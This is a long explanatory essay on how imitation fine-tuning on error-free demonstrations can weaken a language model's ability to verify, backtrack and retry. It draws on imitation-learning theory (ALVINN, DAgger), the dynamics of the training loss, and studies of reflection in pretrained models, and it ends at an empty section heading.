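# Why fine-tuning a language model on error-free demonstrations can weaken its self-checking

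## Background: learning from demonstrations, and what self-checking is

Imitation fine-tuning, which most of the literature calls supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a language model to reproduce demonstrations such as worked solutions, helpful answers, or sequences of actions on a phone or a website. Demonstrations usually show a task going well, with no moment at which anyone notices a mistake, doubts a step or tries again. A model that could do those things before the training may therefore do them less afterwards. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes that claim about models that operate phones.

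### From predicting text to copying demonstrations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An early mistake therefore stays in the input and affects everything generated after it. The model can't delete a wrong line and can only correct it in the text that follows.

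The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous quantity of general text, and at every position an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Imitation fine-tuning continues the same operation on a much smaller and more selective body of text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, write the quantity that training makes small, the loss, as

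L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | s)]

Here s is the context (the task and what has happened so far), a is the action or text that the demonstrator produced in that context, θ stands for the parameters, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to a. E is the average over all context-action pairs in the demonstrations. If an action has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Training lowers the loss only by making the demonstrated actions more probable. The contexts also come from the demonstrations, so the average leaves out any situation that no demonstrator reached. Liu and colleagues add that each example shows the right action but not which competing actions the model should reject, or why.

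### Where demonstrations come from

Developers get demonstrations from people, stronger models and the model being trained. People write out answers, or operate a device while software records the screens and taps. A stronger model can produce the same kinds of demonstrations in bulk for the weaker model to copy. Or the developer lets the model being trained attempt each task many times, checks the final results automatically, and keeps only the attempts with correct results for training. This is outcome filtering, also called rejection sampling or filtered behaviour cloning.

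A policy is the rule a learner uses to pick its next action, and here the policy is the model. On-policy data is text that the model in training produced. Off-policy data comes from another source, such as a person or a different model. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the weakness of off-policy training: the student learns in contexts that its teacher often encounters, which may not be the ones the student ends up in. If the student makes an early mistake of a kind the teacher never makes, it moves further and further from anything in its training. Outcome-filtered attempts avoid some of this because their contexts are the model's own. But they are on-policy only while they are fresh, because the model changes as it trains.

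### A trajectory with a mistake in it

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with the reasoning, the actions and what the environment returned. Suppose a phone has two calendar apps, Calendar for private life and Planner for work, and the user asks an agent to add a Friday meeting to the work calendar. At each step the agent receives a screenshot, writes a short thought and picks an action from a fixed list. Wu and colleagues' list includes Open App, Click, Type, Press Back and Task Complete.

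| Step | Screen | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen | The meeting goes into the calendar | Open App: Calendar |
| 2 | A month full of family birthdays | This is the private calendar, not the work one | Press Back |
| 3 | Home screen | Calendar was the wrong app, so try Planner | Open App: Planner |
| 4 | The working week | Friday is free at three | Click on Friday, 3 pm |
| 5 | An empty entry | Fill in the title | Type: team meeting |
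| 6 | The meeting on Friday | Nothing is left to do | Task Complete |

Self-checking covers what happens in steps 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues divide it into three abilities, which also apply to tasks other than phone use. Verifying means comparing the result of an action with its purpose. Here, the purpose was to open the work calendar, but the result was a screen full of birthdays. Backtracking means undoing the action, here with Press Back. Retrying informed by the mistake means using the failed attempt to choose the next one, here opening Planner.

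These abilities can fail separately. An agent that does not verify enters the meeting among the birthdays and reports success. An agent that notices it is in the wrong app but cannot backtrack stays there. An agent that goes back and then opens Calendar again has verified and backtracked, but it has not used the mistake to choose its next action, so it may repeat the same steps until it reaches its step limit.

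In a written solution, a model uses the same abilities when it recomputes a sum, or drops a line of argument and tries another. Words such as "wait" or "maybe" often mark these places. Such expressions of doubt are evidence of self-checking but are not the same thing, because a model can write "wait" and change nothing, or correct a step without expressing doubt. Saying that a model "notices" an error means that it identifies the error in its text or responds to it in its next action, and assumes nothing about an inner life.

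The trajectory in the table is successful because the meeting ends up in the right calendar, but it is not error-free. An error-free demonstration of the same task opens Planner immediately and is two steps shorter. Outcome filtering keeps both trajectories, since a program that checks the work calendar afterwards finds the same entry either way. They differ considerably as training material because only the longer one contains the screen with the birthdays and a sensible response to it.

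The distinction between successful and error-free trajectories is easy to miss because people often use "successful" for both. A careful person or a strong model will mostly produce trajectories that are both successful and error-free, and Wu and colleagues describe the usual training data for phone-control models as "nearly error-free". Later cleaning can also turn successful trajectories into error-free ones. In their own online training, Wu and colleagues filter successful trajectories a second time, step by step. The effect of such a filter on self-checking depends on which steps it removes. If it discards the mistake in step 1 but keeps the correction in step 2 with its context, the model can still train on the correction, but if it discards the whole detour, only an error-free demonstration remains.

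### Demonstrations without recoveries before language models

Researchers met the problem of error-free demonstrations in driving long before they met it in language models. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than from a driver. These showed the road in many positions, including views from off the centre line. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a live driver, but warned that in that case the network "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving" and would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

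Two years later, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) described training with a live driver. A person drove the van while the network learned to match the steering to the camera image. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data contained no examples of corrections, but a network driving by itself will sometimes stray. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, creating 14 extra images in which the van appeared off centre. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction for each one to allow for the displacement. Trained with these images on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau reports no comparison run without the shifted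 images, so the paper does not show how much they helped.

A more obvious remedy was to have the driver swerve on purpose and steer back. In a later chapter, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why the project rejected it. The network would have learned to copy the swerve too, unless someone switched learning off during each swerve and on again for the return. Swerving in traffic was also dangerous. The first objection also applies to the calendar example. A model that imitates the whole trajectory learns to press Back when it sees the birthdays, but it also learns to open the wrong app at step 1.

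Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, treat the same difficulty mathematically. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε, on average, in the situations that the expert visits, and a task has T steps. If the steps were separate exam questions, the learner would make about Tε mistakes. But its actions determine which situations come next, and the guarantee then weakens to a bound that Ross and Bagnell (2010) had proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*:

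J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the total expected cost over the task, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of around ε at each. That mistake may lead to a situation absent from the demonstrations. A low error rate on the expert's situations doesn't guarantee a low one there, and in the worst case every remaining step also goes wrong, for a cost of up to T. Multiplying the T possible steps by the probability ε and the cost T gives T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the intuition as "the inability to get back on track once the learner makes a mistake".

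With 50 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, counting mistakes as if the steps were separate exam questions gives an expected half a mistake, while the upper bound is 25. The actual expected number can be well above half. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input but has to use its own previous output at test time. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes for the same numbers. Imitation fine-tuning puts a language model in much the same position, because the model learns to predict each token from a demonstrator's preceding text but has to continue its own text when it is used.

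Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached. Those answers join the training data, the learner trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data contains the learner's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The extra loss now grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight after it. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T. When mistakes cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

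In experiments with two video games, the demonstrations did not include recoveries from the mistakes the learner made. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, a controller trained on a human's laps kept falling off. More laps did not help, because they all looked alike and none contained a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller that imitated it often got stuck against an obstacle, in a position the expert had never been in.

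DAgger can use a stronger language model as the expert for a weaker one, but Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* points out that querying the expert at every step means running it on a new context each time.

The quadratic growth is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, can reach linear growth if the learner applies the same parameters at every step, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner's class of policies includes the expert's. Quadratic growth can remain when the expert's choices vary at random, as they do for people and for language models that sample their tokens. It therefore remains a concern here, but T²ε should not be read as a forecast for a particular model.

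### What a language model may have to lose

The kart controller that learned only from a human's laps could not recover from errors because it had never been taught to, and Pomerleau added the shifted images to ALVINN's training to prevent the same problem. Both systems started with no driving skill, so demonstrations without recoveries could fail to teach them to recover but could not remove an ability they already had. A language model has been pretrained before imitation fine-tuning, and has often had instruction or reasoning training too, so it may already be able to verify, backtrack and retry. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations that lack these behaviors might weaken those abilities.

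ALVINN had a second problem that is closer to this one. Pomerleau warned that training on a long stretch of straight road would make the network "forget" what it had learned from earlier examples of curves and always steer straight ahead. To help prevent this, the program kept a buffer of 200 recent road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time, so that older and more varied views stayed in the training.

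The question is whether imitation fine-tuning on error-free demonstrations similarly weakens self-checking, making a language model that can find and repair its own mistakes do so less often, and if so, how. A model that checks itself less may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it when an error occurs. It would have to be taught a lost ability again, but would need only the right occasion or incentive to use one it still has.

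## How the training loss can make checking rarer

Part of the answer follows from the loss alone. For a task x and a demonstration made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss in imitation fine-tuning is

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t stands for the demonstrated tokens before position t. This is the loss −E[log π_θ(a | s)] written out token by token for one demonstration, and its usual name is cross-entropy. Tokens that the demonstrator could have written but didn't, such as "wait", do not appear in the sum. They tend to lose probability anyway, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one and training raises the probability of a different token.

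### Where the loss is smallest

Take a context that occurs many times in the demonstrations, and let q be the fraction of those occurrences in which the next token is "wait". If the model gives "wait" the probability p, and all other tokens count as one alternative, the average loss in that context is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is zero at p = q, so the loss is smallest when the model's probability equals the frequency in the data. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same for any number of possible tokens. If "wait" follows the context 10 times out of 200, the best probability for it is 5 per cent, and if it never follows, the best probability is zero. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that minimising cross-entropy means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, so training text without "wait" favours a model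 that never writes it.

This result holds whether or not a check would have been useful. A person who checks a sum in their head, or glances at an answer key, writes the same tokens as a person who doesn't check, so the loss is the same for both.

A few hundred tokens into a worked solution, the exact text is usually unique, so the demonstrated next token has a frequency of one and every alternative has a frequency of zero, including equally good ones. According to *SED-SFT* (2026), this drives the model towards the single demonstrated path and makes its output less varied. In practice, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, point to limits on optimisation, data and what the model can express. How much checking disappears therefore depends on how fast its probability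 falls during training and when the developer stops.

### How fast a missing check fades

A simplified calculation shows roughly how fast training makes checking rarer. Suppose a model has only two options at each step, to check or to continue, and every demonstration continues. The model computes a score for each option, a for checking and b for continuing, and softmax converts these to probabilities, so the probability of checking is p = e^a / (e^a + e^b). *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score as the predicted probability minus the target. The target is 0 for checking and 1 for continuing, so the slopes are p and (1 − p) − 1 = −p. An update with step size η subtracts η times the slope from each score, so a falls by ηp, b rises by ηp, and the gap b − a widens by 2ηp.

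Rearranging the softmax gives 1/p = 1 + e^(b − a). Widening the gap by a small amount 2ηp multiplies e^(b − a) by about 1 + 2ηp. Since e^(b − a) equals (1 − p)/p, the update adds about 2η(1 − p) to 1/p, and when p is small this is nearly the constant 2η. So 1/p grows roughly linearly with the number of updates, while p itself drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. With η = 0.5, 1/p grows by about one per update:

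| Updates (about) | 1/p | Probability of a check at one step | Chance of at least one check in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 40 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 80 | 100 | 1% | 18% |
| 180 | 200 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1,980 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

The last column is the chance of at least one check in 20 steps, 1 − (1 − p)^20, assuming that the steps are independent. The share of tasks with at least one check falls from about two in three to one in ten. Reducing p tenfold again takes ten times as many updates.

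The probability never reaches zero, because finite scores cannot produce a zero probability. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove a similar general result for linear classifiers on data that they can classify without error. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but no finite weights bring it to zero. The loss in the two-token model is close to p when p is small, so p falls at the same rate. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the flow of probability to the target tokens "unbounded" because cross-entropy keeps reducing the probabilities of the alternatives, however small they become. The paper also discusses replacement losses that limit this flow.

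The loss erodes strong checking habits fastest, provided that the demonstrations pass through the places where the model has them. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the correction towards a demonstrated token grows as the model's probability for that token shrinks. In the two-token model, the push away from checking is proportional to p, the probability of checking. A demonstration that continues without checking therefore pushes 18 times as hard at a place where the starting model would check 90 per cent of the time as at a place where it would check 5 per cent of the time.

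The update counts in the table do not apply to real models, where each update changes parameters that thousands of other predictions also use. Using a single p for every step is also a simplification, and some checks are more useful than others. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined passages in which a model stops only to confirm what it has already written. The first tokens of these passages had markedly lower probabilities than the first tokens of other kinds of reflection. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the answers without hurting performance, partly because other words could still start a reflection when needed. A model can therefore check less often without harm, and counting "wait" tokens alone does not show whether it has become worse at catching errors.

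### What filtering leaves in the data

Whether the demonstrations contain any corrections depends on how the developer selects them. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts, 30 per cent of which contain one error each, and repairs 80 per cent of those errors. Suppose also that an attempt gives the right result unless it contains an unrepaired error.

| Attempts | Number | Outcome filtering | Error-free traces only |
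|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 700 | keeps | keeps |
| Error, repaired | 240 | keeps | discards |
| Error, not repaired | 60 | discards | discards |
| Share of kept data with a correction | | 240/940, about 26% | 0/700, none |

The two filters have very different effects on the contexts that follow an error. The teacher repaired 80 per cent of its errors, but the repair rate in the outcome-filtered data is 100 per cent because the filter removed the 60 attempts without a repair. By the frequency argument, training on these data raises the probability of a correction after an error above the teacher's rate. However, the model also trains on 240 mistakes, and Pomerleau objected to deliberate swerving for the same reason.

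The filters produce more similar data when the teacher makes fewer errors. If only 3 per cent of attempts contain an error and the teacher again repairs 80 per cent of them, corrections appear in about 2.4 per cent of the outcome-filtered data, which is then nearly error-free.

### Contexts with a mistake in them

The frequency of corrections after an error is undefined in the error-free data because there are no errors to count. This makes the argument harder than the two-token model suggests. Saunshi and colleagues state the frequency result only for contexts that can occur in the data. For each of those contexts, the minimum of the loss fixes the model's probabilities. Two models could behave identically except on the screen full of family birthdays, where one presses Back and the other types in the meeting. That screen never appears in demonstrations that always open the right calendar,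 so both models have exactly the same loss on them.

The two-token calculation therefore applies only to contexts that contain no mistake. Checking after a real mistake can weaken only because a language model uses the same parameters in all contexts, so an update in one context also shifts predictions in others. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each context, error-free demonstrations would change only the entries for correct contexts. The model would stop double-checking correct work but still catch every error it caught before.

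Ren and Sutherland analyse this spillover. For a single update on the training context x_u with demonstrated token y_u, the change in another context x_o is approximately

Δ log π(y | x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

G is the prediction minus the target, as in the two-token model, and sets the size and direction of the push. K measures how similar the two contexts are for this particular model. It is large when the parameter changes that move the scores in one context also move them in the other. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The lay summary of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reduces this to two factors, the similarity of the two examples and the strength of the update. For example, when a network trains on an image of a handwritten 4, it also becomes more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, while its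 classification of dissimilar digits barely changes.

Ren and Sutherland then measured the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and tracked the probability of various responses to 500 of the questions. Fluent responses that the models never trained on, such as paraphrases of the demonstrated answer, became slightly more probable at first and then less probable. They rose because training on an answer also raises the probability of similar text, and later fell because training lowers the probability of everything other than the demonstrated answer. Scrambled word sequences, which resemble nothing in the training data, lost probability from the start. The demonstrated answer to one question also became steadily more probable as a response to a different question, where it was wrong.

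That last result resembles what would have to happen for self-checking to weaken. Continuing is the right response after a correct step, but training could make it more probable after a wrong step too. This is only an analogy, because the experiment did not involve mistakes and both questions were in the training set.

The formula suggests that such spillover is most likely when an error leaves no visible trace, because the context that contains it looks like a correct one. For example, a solution with a wrong sign in line three still reads like a correct solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, separate corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed test, from corrections that begin with a doubt when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In four reasoning models, between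 22 and 35 per cent of corrections started from doubt alone, as judged by GPT-5. These corrections are the most vulnerable to error-free training. Checking should hold up better after an error message or an unexpected screen, because those contexts differ more from the demonstrations.

Contexts that look different to a person may still be similar to the model, so training on one can affect its behavior in the other. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, whatever they were about. When a phone-control model has just opened the wrong app, its input still has the same instructions, list of actions and style of thought as any demonstration, which may raise the similarity. The effect also depends on whether the correcting action has other uses. If the demonstrations include Press Back for ordinary navigation, the model is still trained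 to use it. But if Press Back only undoes mistakes, error-free demonstrations never contain it, and its probability can fall in every context at once. Longer training and larger updates make each of these effects stronger.

### Four explanations to tell apart

If a model does check less after imitation fine-tuning, the loss and the shared parameters leave several possible reasons, which call for different remedies.

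The training loss can suppress checking directly. Correct demonstrations continue at many points where the starting model would sometimes have stopped to check. Training the model to continue at those points makes checking rarer after correct steps, and the decline spreads to wrong ones. If this account is right, and two sets of demonstrations differ only in whether they include checks, the model trained on the set without checks should check less after both correct steps and mistakes.

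Error-free fine-tuning should also weaken a model's tendency to express doubt more than its ability to act on doubt. If the demonstrations never contain "wait", they include no examples of what follows it, so training can change what the model writes after the word only indirectly. Inserting the word by hand should then restore much of the checking. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions from two pretrained models at various points and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15 per cent of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. When the cut came near the end of the attempt, almost none did so without the phrase. Running the same test on a model before and after error-free fine-tuning would show whether it had lost the ability to act on doubt or only the tendency to express it.

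In a second paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, the same group (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether losing doubt words does any harm. While training a reasoning model on maths problems with reinforcement learning, they penalised each use of ten doubt words, even in correct attempts. The model's solutions became shorter and its scores fell. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt words can do harm, but the researchers suppressed them deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show whether error-free demonstrations suppress checking strongly enough to matter.

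**No practice in error states.** Fine-tuning may teach a model a new set of actions and a new format for its thoughts. If every example comes from a run where nothing went wrong, the model never learns to apply its existing ability to check in the new format, and its own mistakes then take it further from the demonstrations, as happened in the kart race. Checks after correct steps could stay as common as before. Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections should help, especially if the mistakes are the model's own, but extra confirmations of correct steps should help little. It would count strongly against this explanation if the starting model handled the same errors well in the same format and handled them worse after training, because lack of practice can leave an ability undeveloped but does not by itself remove one that already works.

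Some evidence suggests that the source of the mistakes matters. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises a 2024 finding by Kumar and colleagues that models fine-tuned on examples of self-correction could repair the errors of the model they started from, but not their own new ones.

Even practice on suitable errors may not be enough, because a lower loss on corrections need not mean more corrections in use. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, took incorrect solutions by two Qwen3 models, cut them off at an error, and had a copy of the model write a correction with the worked solution in its input. After training on these corrections, the models were better at predicting corrections for new problems. But when they had to continue from an error by themselves, they recovered less often than models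 trained by the standard method without these corrections. The test was small, with 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other, and it left little room for improvement because the untrained models already solved 86 to 92 per cent of them.

Developers often produce demonstrations by giving a model the solution and asking it to write out the reasoning. The resulting text expresses little doubt because the model already had the solution. Another model fine-tuned on this text learns to write with the same confidence, even though it isn't given the solution.

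Kim and colleagues' self-distillation paper studies models that learn from a better-informed copy of themselves. They measured how seeing the solution affects the model writing the answer. On 100 problems, a reasoning model without help used an average of 182.5 doubt words per answer. With the full solution in its input, it used 8.8. Shorter answers account for part of the drop, since their length fell from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, but doubt words also fell from about 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens.

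A model that writes demonstrations with the worked solution in its input can also get past an error without identifying it. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models of three sizes partial solutions that contained a verified mistake. The models reached a valid answer in 74.5 to 88.5 per cent of attempts with the worked solution and 48.5 to 66 per cent without it. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models whether a partial solution was correct so far. Even with the worked solution, the models flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Having the solution did not cause this weakness, because the models also judged unreliably without it. But it let them write good endings without diagnosing the mistake, and those endings give a student model no example of a diagnosis to learn from.

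This explanation overlaps with direct suppression, because demonstrators who already know the solution tend to write text without checks. An experimenter can separate the two by instructing a model to leave out its doubts without showing it the solution. If training on that text does as much damage as training on text by an informed writer, the missing doubts are enough to explain the harm. If it does less, the unjustified confidence also contributes, and the difference should be largest on unfamiliar problems, where the student has the most reason to be uncertain.

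Self-checking may weaken as part of general forgetting, since any fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and can harm many abilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* warns that strong corrections can overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining. *SRFT* (2025) compared models by their token probabilities and found that reinforcement learning after imitation fine-tuning improved the model while moving it back towards the original model. This suggests that imitation had moved it too far.

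Fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident when the training data has no particular shortage of checks. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), a model fine-tuned with cross-entropy on maths problems became very confident in its answers, though only some were right. As training went on, the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct fell, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

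If forgetting alone explains the decline in checking, training on demonstrations that include expressions of doubt should reduce checking as much as training on demonstrations without them, and abilities unrelated to checking should decline too. However, text that includes doubts may also be closer to what the starting model would have written, and more probable text causes smaller updates. A fair comparison therefore has to match how much the model changes, as well as the number and correctness of the examples.

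General disruption does not necessarily reduce checking. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes a model that learned from imitating a stronger expert, applying one type of calculation in 76.1 per cent of cases, up from 30.8. On a payroll audit, it worked out the correct answer but kept re-checking until the run ended and never submitted it. The paper attributes the failure to the expert's style of planning, which the weaker model copied but could not follow through. This is a single example, but the model re-checked too much, whereas direct suppression would be expected to make it re-check less.

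## How much self-checking a pretrained model has to lose

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's self-checking only if the model could already check itself. It was unclear whether pretrained models could. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that reflection had emerged in its reasoning model R1 through reinforcement learning, which suggested that pretraining alone did not produce it. If so, a pretrained model has little self-checking to lose from fine-tuning on error-free demonstrations.

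### Errors planted in a worked solution

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) looked for reflection in models still in pretraining. They used 40 published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2, a family of open models, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoint had trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion.

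One of the six test sets consisted of 1,319 school maths problems with correct worked solutions. The researchers had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each solution as a short computer program, put an error into the program, and turn it back into prose. The seven kinds of error included a wrong starting quantity, an altered calculation, a pointless extra step and a missing necessary one. After discarding solutions whose final answer hadn't changed, the researchers had 9,070 fluent but faulty ones. They gave each checkpoint a problem, a faulty solution and the word "Wait," and had it continue from there. The other test sets covered logic puzzles, computer code and trivia.

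In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test set, the model reached the right answer at least once, though a single success among thousands of attempts was enough to count. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six test sets. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen only 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its main pretraining run, continued one puzzle with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected the total.

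The word "Wait," is itself a hint, so Shah and colleagues also ran one maths set with no hint and with the much stronger hint "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain "Wait," fitted a simple mixture of the other two conditions:

accuracy = e · B + (1 − e) · A

Here e is the share of continuations in which the model explicitly acknowledges an error. B is its accuracy when the prompt announces the mistake, and A is its accuracy when it gets no hint and does not mention an error. Suppose B is 60 per cent and A is 10 per cent. A model that acknowledges an error in a fifth of its continuations scores 20 per cent, and one that does so in half scores 35 per cent, although both are equally good at repairs. In the experiment, a model that had acknowledged an error after "Wait," repaired it about as well as a model that had been told of one. Acknowledgement also became more frequent as pretraining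 went on. Fine-tuning that lowered e but left B unchanged would therefore make a model worse at recovering from errors without removing its ability to repair them.

The checkpoints did less well with their own mistakes. The researchers used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly, and gave each checkpoint its own wrong solution followed by "Wait,". At least one correction appeared in 154 of the 240 combinations. Pretraining correlated with accuracy at 0.32 or lower on three of the six sets, but with explicit acknowledgement of an error at 0.73 or higher on four of them. With more pretraining, the models therefore improved more at saying something was wrong than at correcting it. Part of the reason is that the questions were chosen to be too hard for the models.

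The study also uses a generous measure of reflection, which counts any right answer after a faulty solution, even if the model ignored the faulty text and solved the problem afresh. Without a hint, the checkpoints shown faulty reasoning in the maths problems gave a higher probability to the wrong answer it led to than to the right one. The gap narrowed during pretraining and nearly closed in some checkpoints of the largest model, but it never reversed.

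### Reflection inside a model that rarely shows it

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B visibly reconsidered its reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. Without hints, it did so in about 0.6 per cent of its solutions. The researchers then took solutions by a reasoning model of the same size, cut them off just before the word "wait", and let the pretrained model continue. It then reconsidered its reasoning in 18.6 per cent of cases. The reasoning model itself does so in nearly all its solutions.

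Some of that increase may be imitation of style. The borrowed text is chatty and hesitant ("Okay, so I need to…"), and a model that predicts text well should predict more hesitation after it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also examined the models' hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model computes for a token at each layer, and the model eventually derives the next token's probabilities from these numbers. They compared the hidden states at tokens just before a "wait", which were often full stops, with those at the same kinds of token where no "wait" followed within the next 100 tokens. In a two-dimensional map, the two groups formed separate clusters in both the pretrained model and the reasoning model.

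Clusters of this kind are weak evidence of self-checking, because any model that can predict "wait" has to distinguish the places where it is likely. The next experiment is more convincing. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first, which gives a direction v, and changed the hidden state h at one layer while the model was writing:

h′ = h + α · v · ⟨h, v⟩

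The product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the hidden state already points along v, and α sets the strength of the change. With a positive α and no training, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 44.8 to 56.8 per cent. Its answers also became twice as long, but length alone does not explain the gain. Adding "wait" whenever the model stopped early made its answers three times as long but raised the score only to 46.0 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, a positive α lowered the model's score by 1.4 points.

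Pretraining appears to leave a model with some mechanism for reconsidering its work, but the model almost never uses it on its own. However, finding this mechanism in the pretrained model required text from a reasoning model, and a higher score does not show that the extra text helped catch particular errors.

### What starting habits are worth in later training

A rare habit can still matter a great deal if a developer plans to train the model further. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two pretrained models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. The player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar, low level, but after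 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the games and Llama about 30 per cent.

The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, count four behaviours in the solutions: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting the problem into smaller steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target).

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times Qwen's size. This difference matters because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model does in its successful attempts, so it cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs in them.

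To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. They used 1,000 Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had told to use particular behaviours. After priming with solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved in reinforcement learning as much as Qwen, or more. When the priming data contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded. Longer answers alone did not help. Llama models primed on equally long reasoning filled with placeholder tokens ended at 30 to 35 per cent, about the same as the unprimed Llama.

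In another version, the researchers primed Llama only on solutions that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as the model primed on correct solutions, presumably because the later training rewarded only correct answers. Outcome filtering would have discarded all of these examples.

In the control runs, the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen on a thousand solutions with an empty reasoning section. This was enough to suppress habits from pretraining, and the model stopped exploring the four behaviours in the reinforcement learning that followed. But these examples contained no reasoning, so the result does not show that error-free reasoning would have had the same effect.

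Pretraining text offers few examples of these habits. Gandhi and colleagues used a model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected and rewritten to contain the four behaviours. In reinforcement learning, this model improved about as much as Qwen, while a model given the same amount of text with few examples of the behaviours improved only slightly. These training experiments used one game and models with 3 billion parameters, and backtracking is unusually useful in a game that consists of trying combinations. Within that setting, the controlled comparison shows that a fairly small amount of text can determine whether a model improves substantially in later training.

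### How often models correct themselves unprompted

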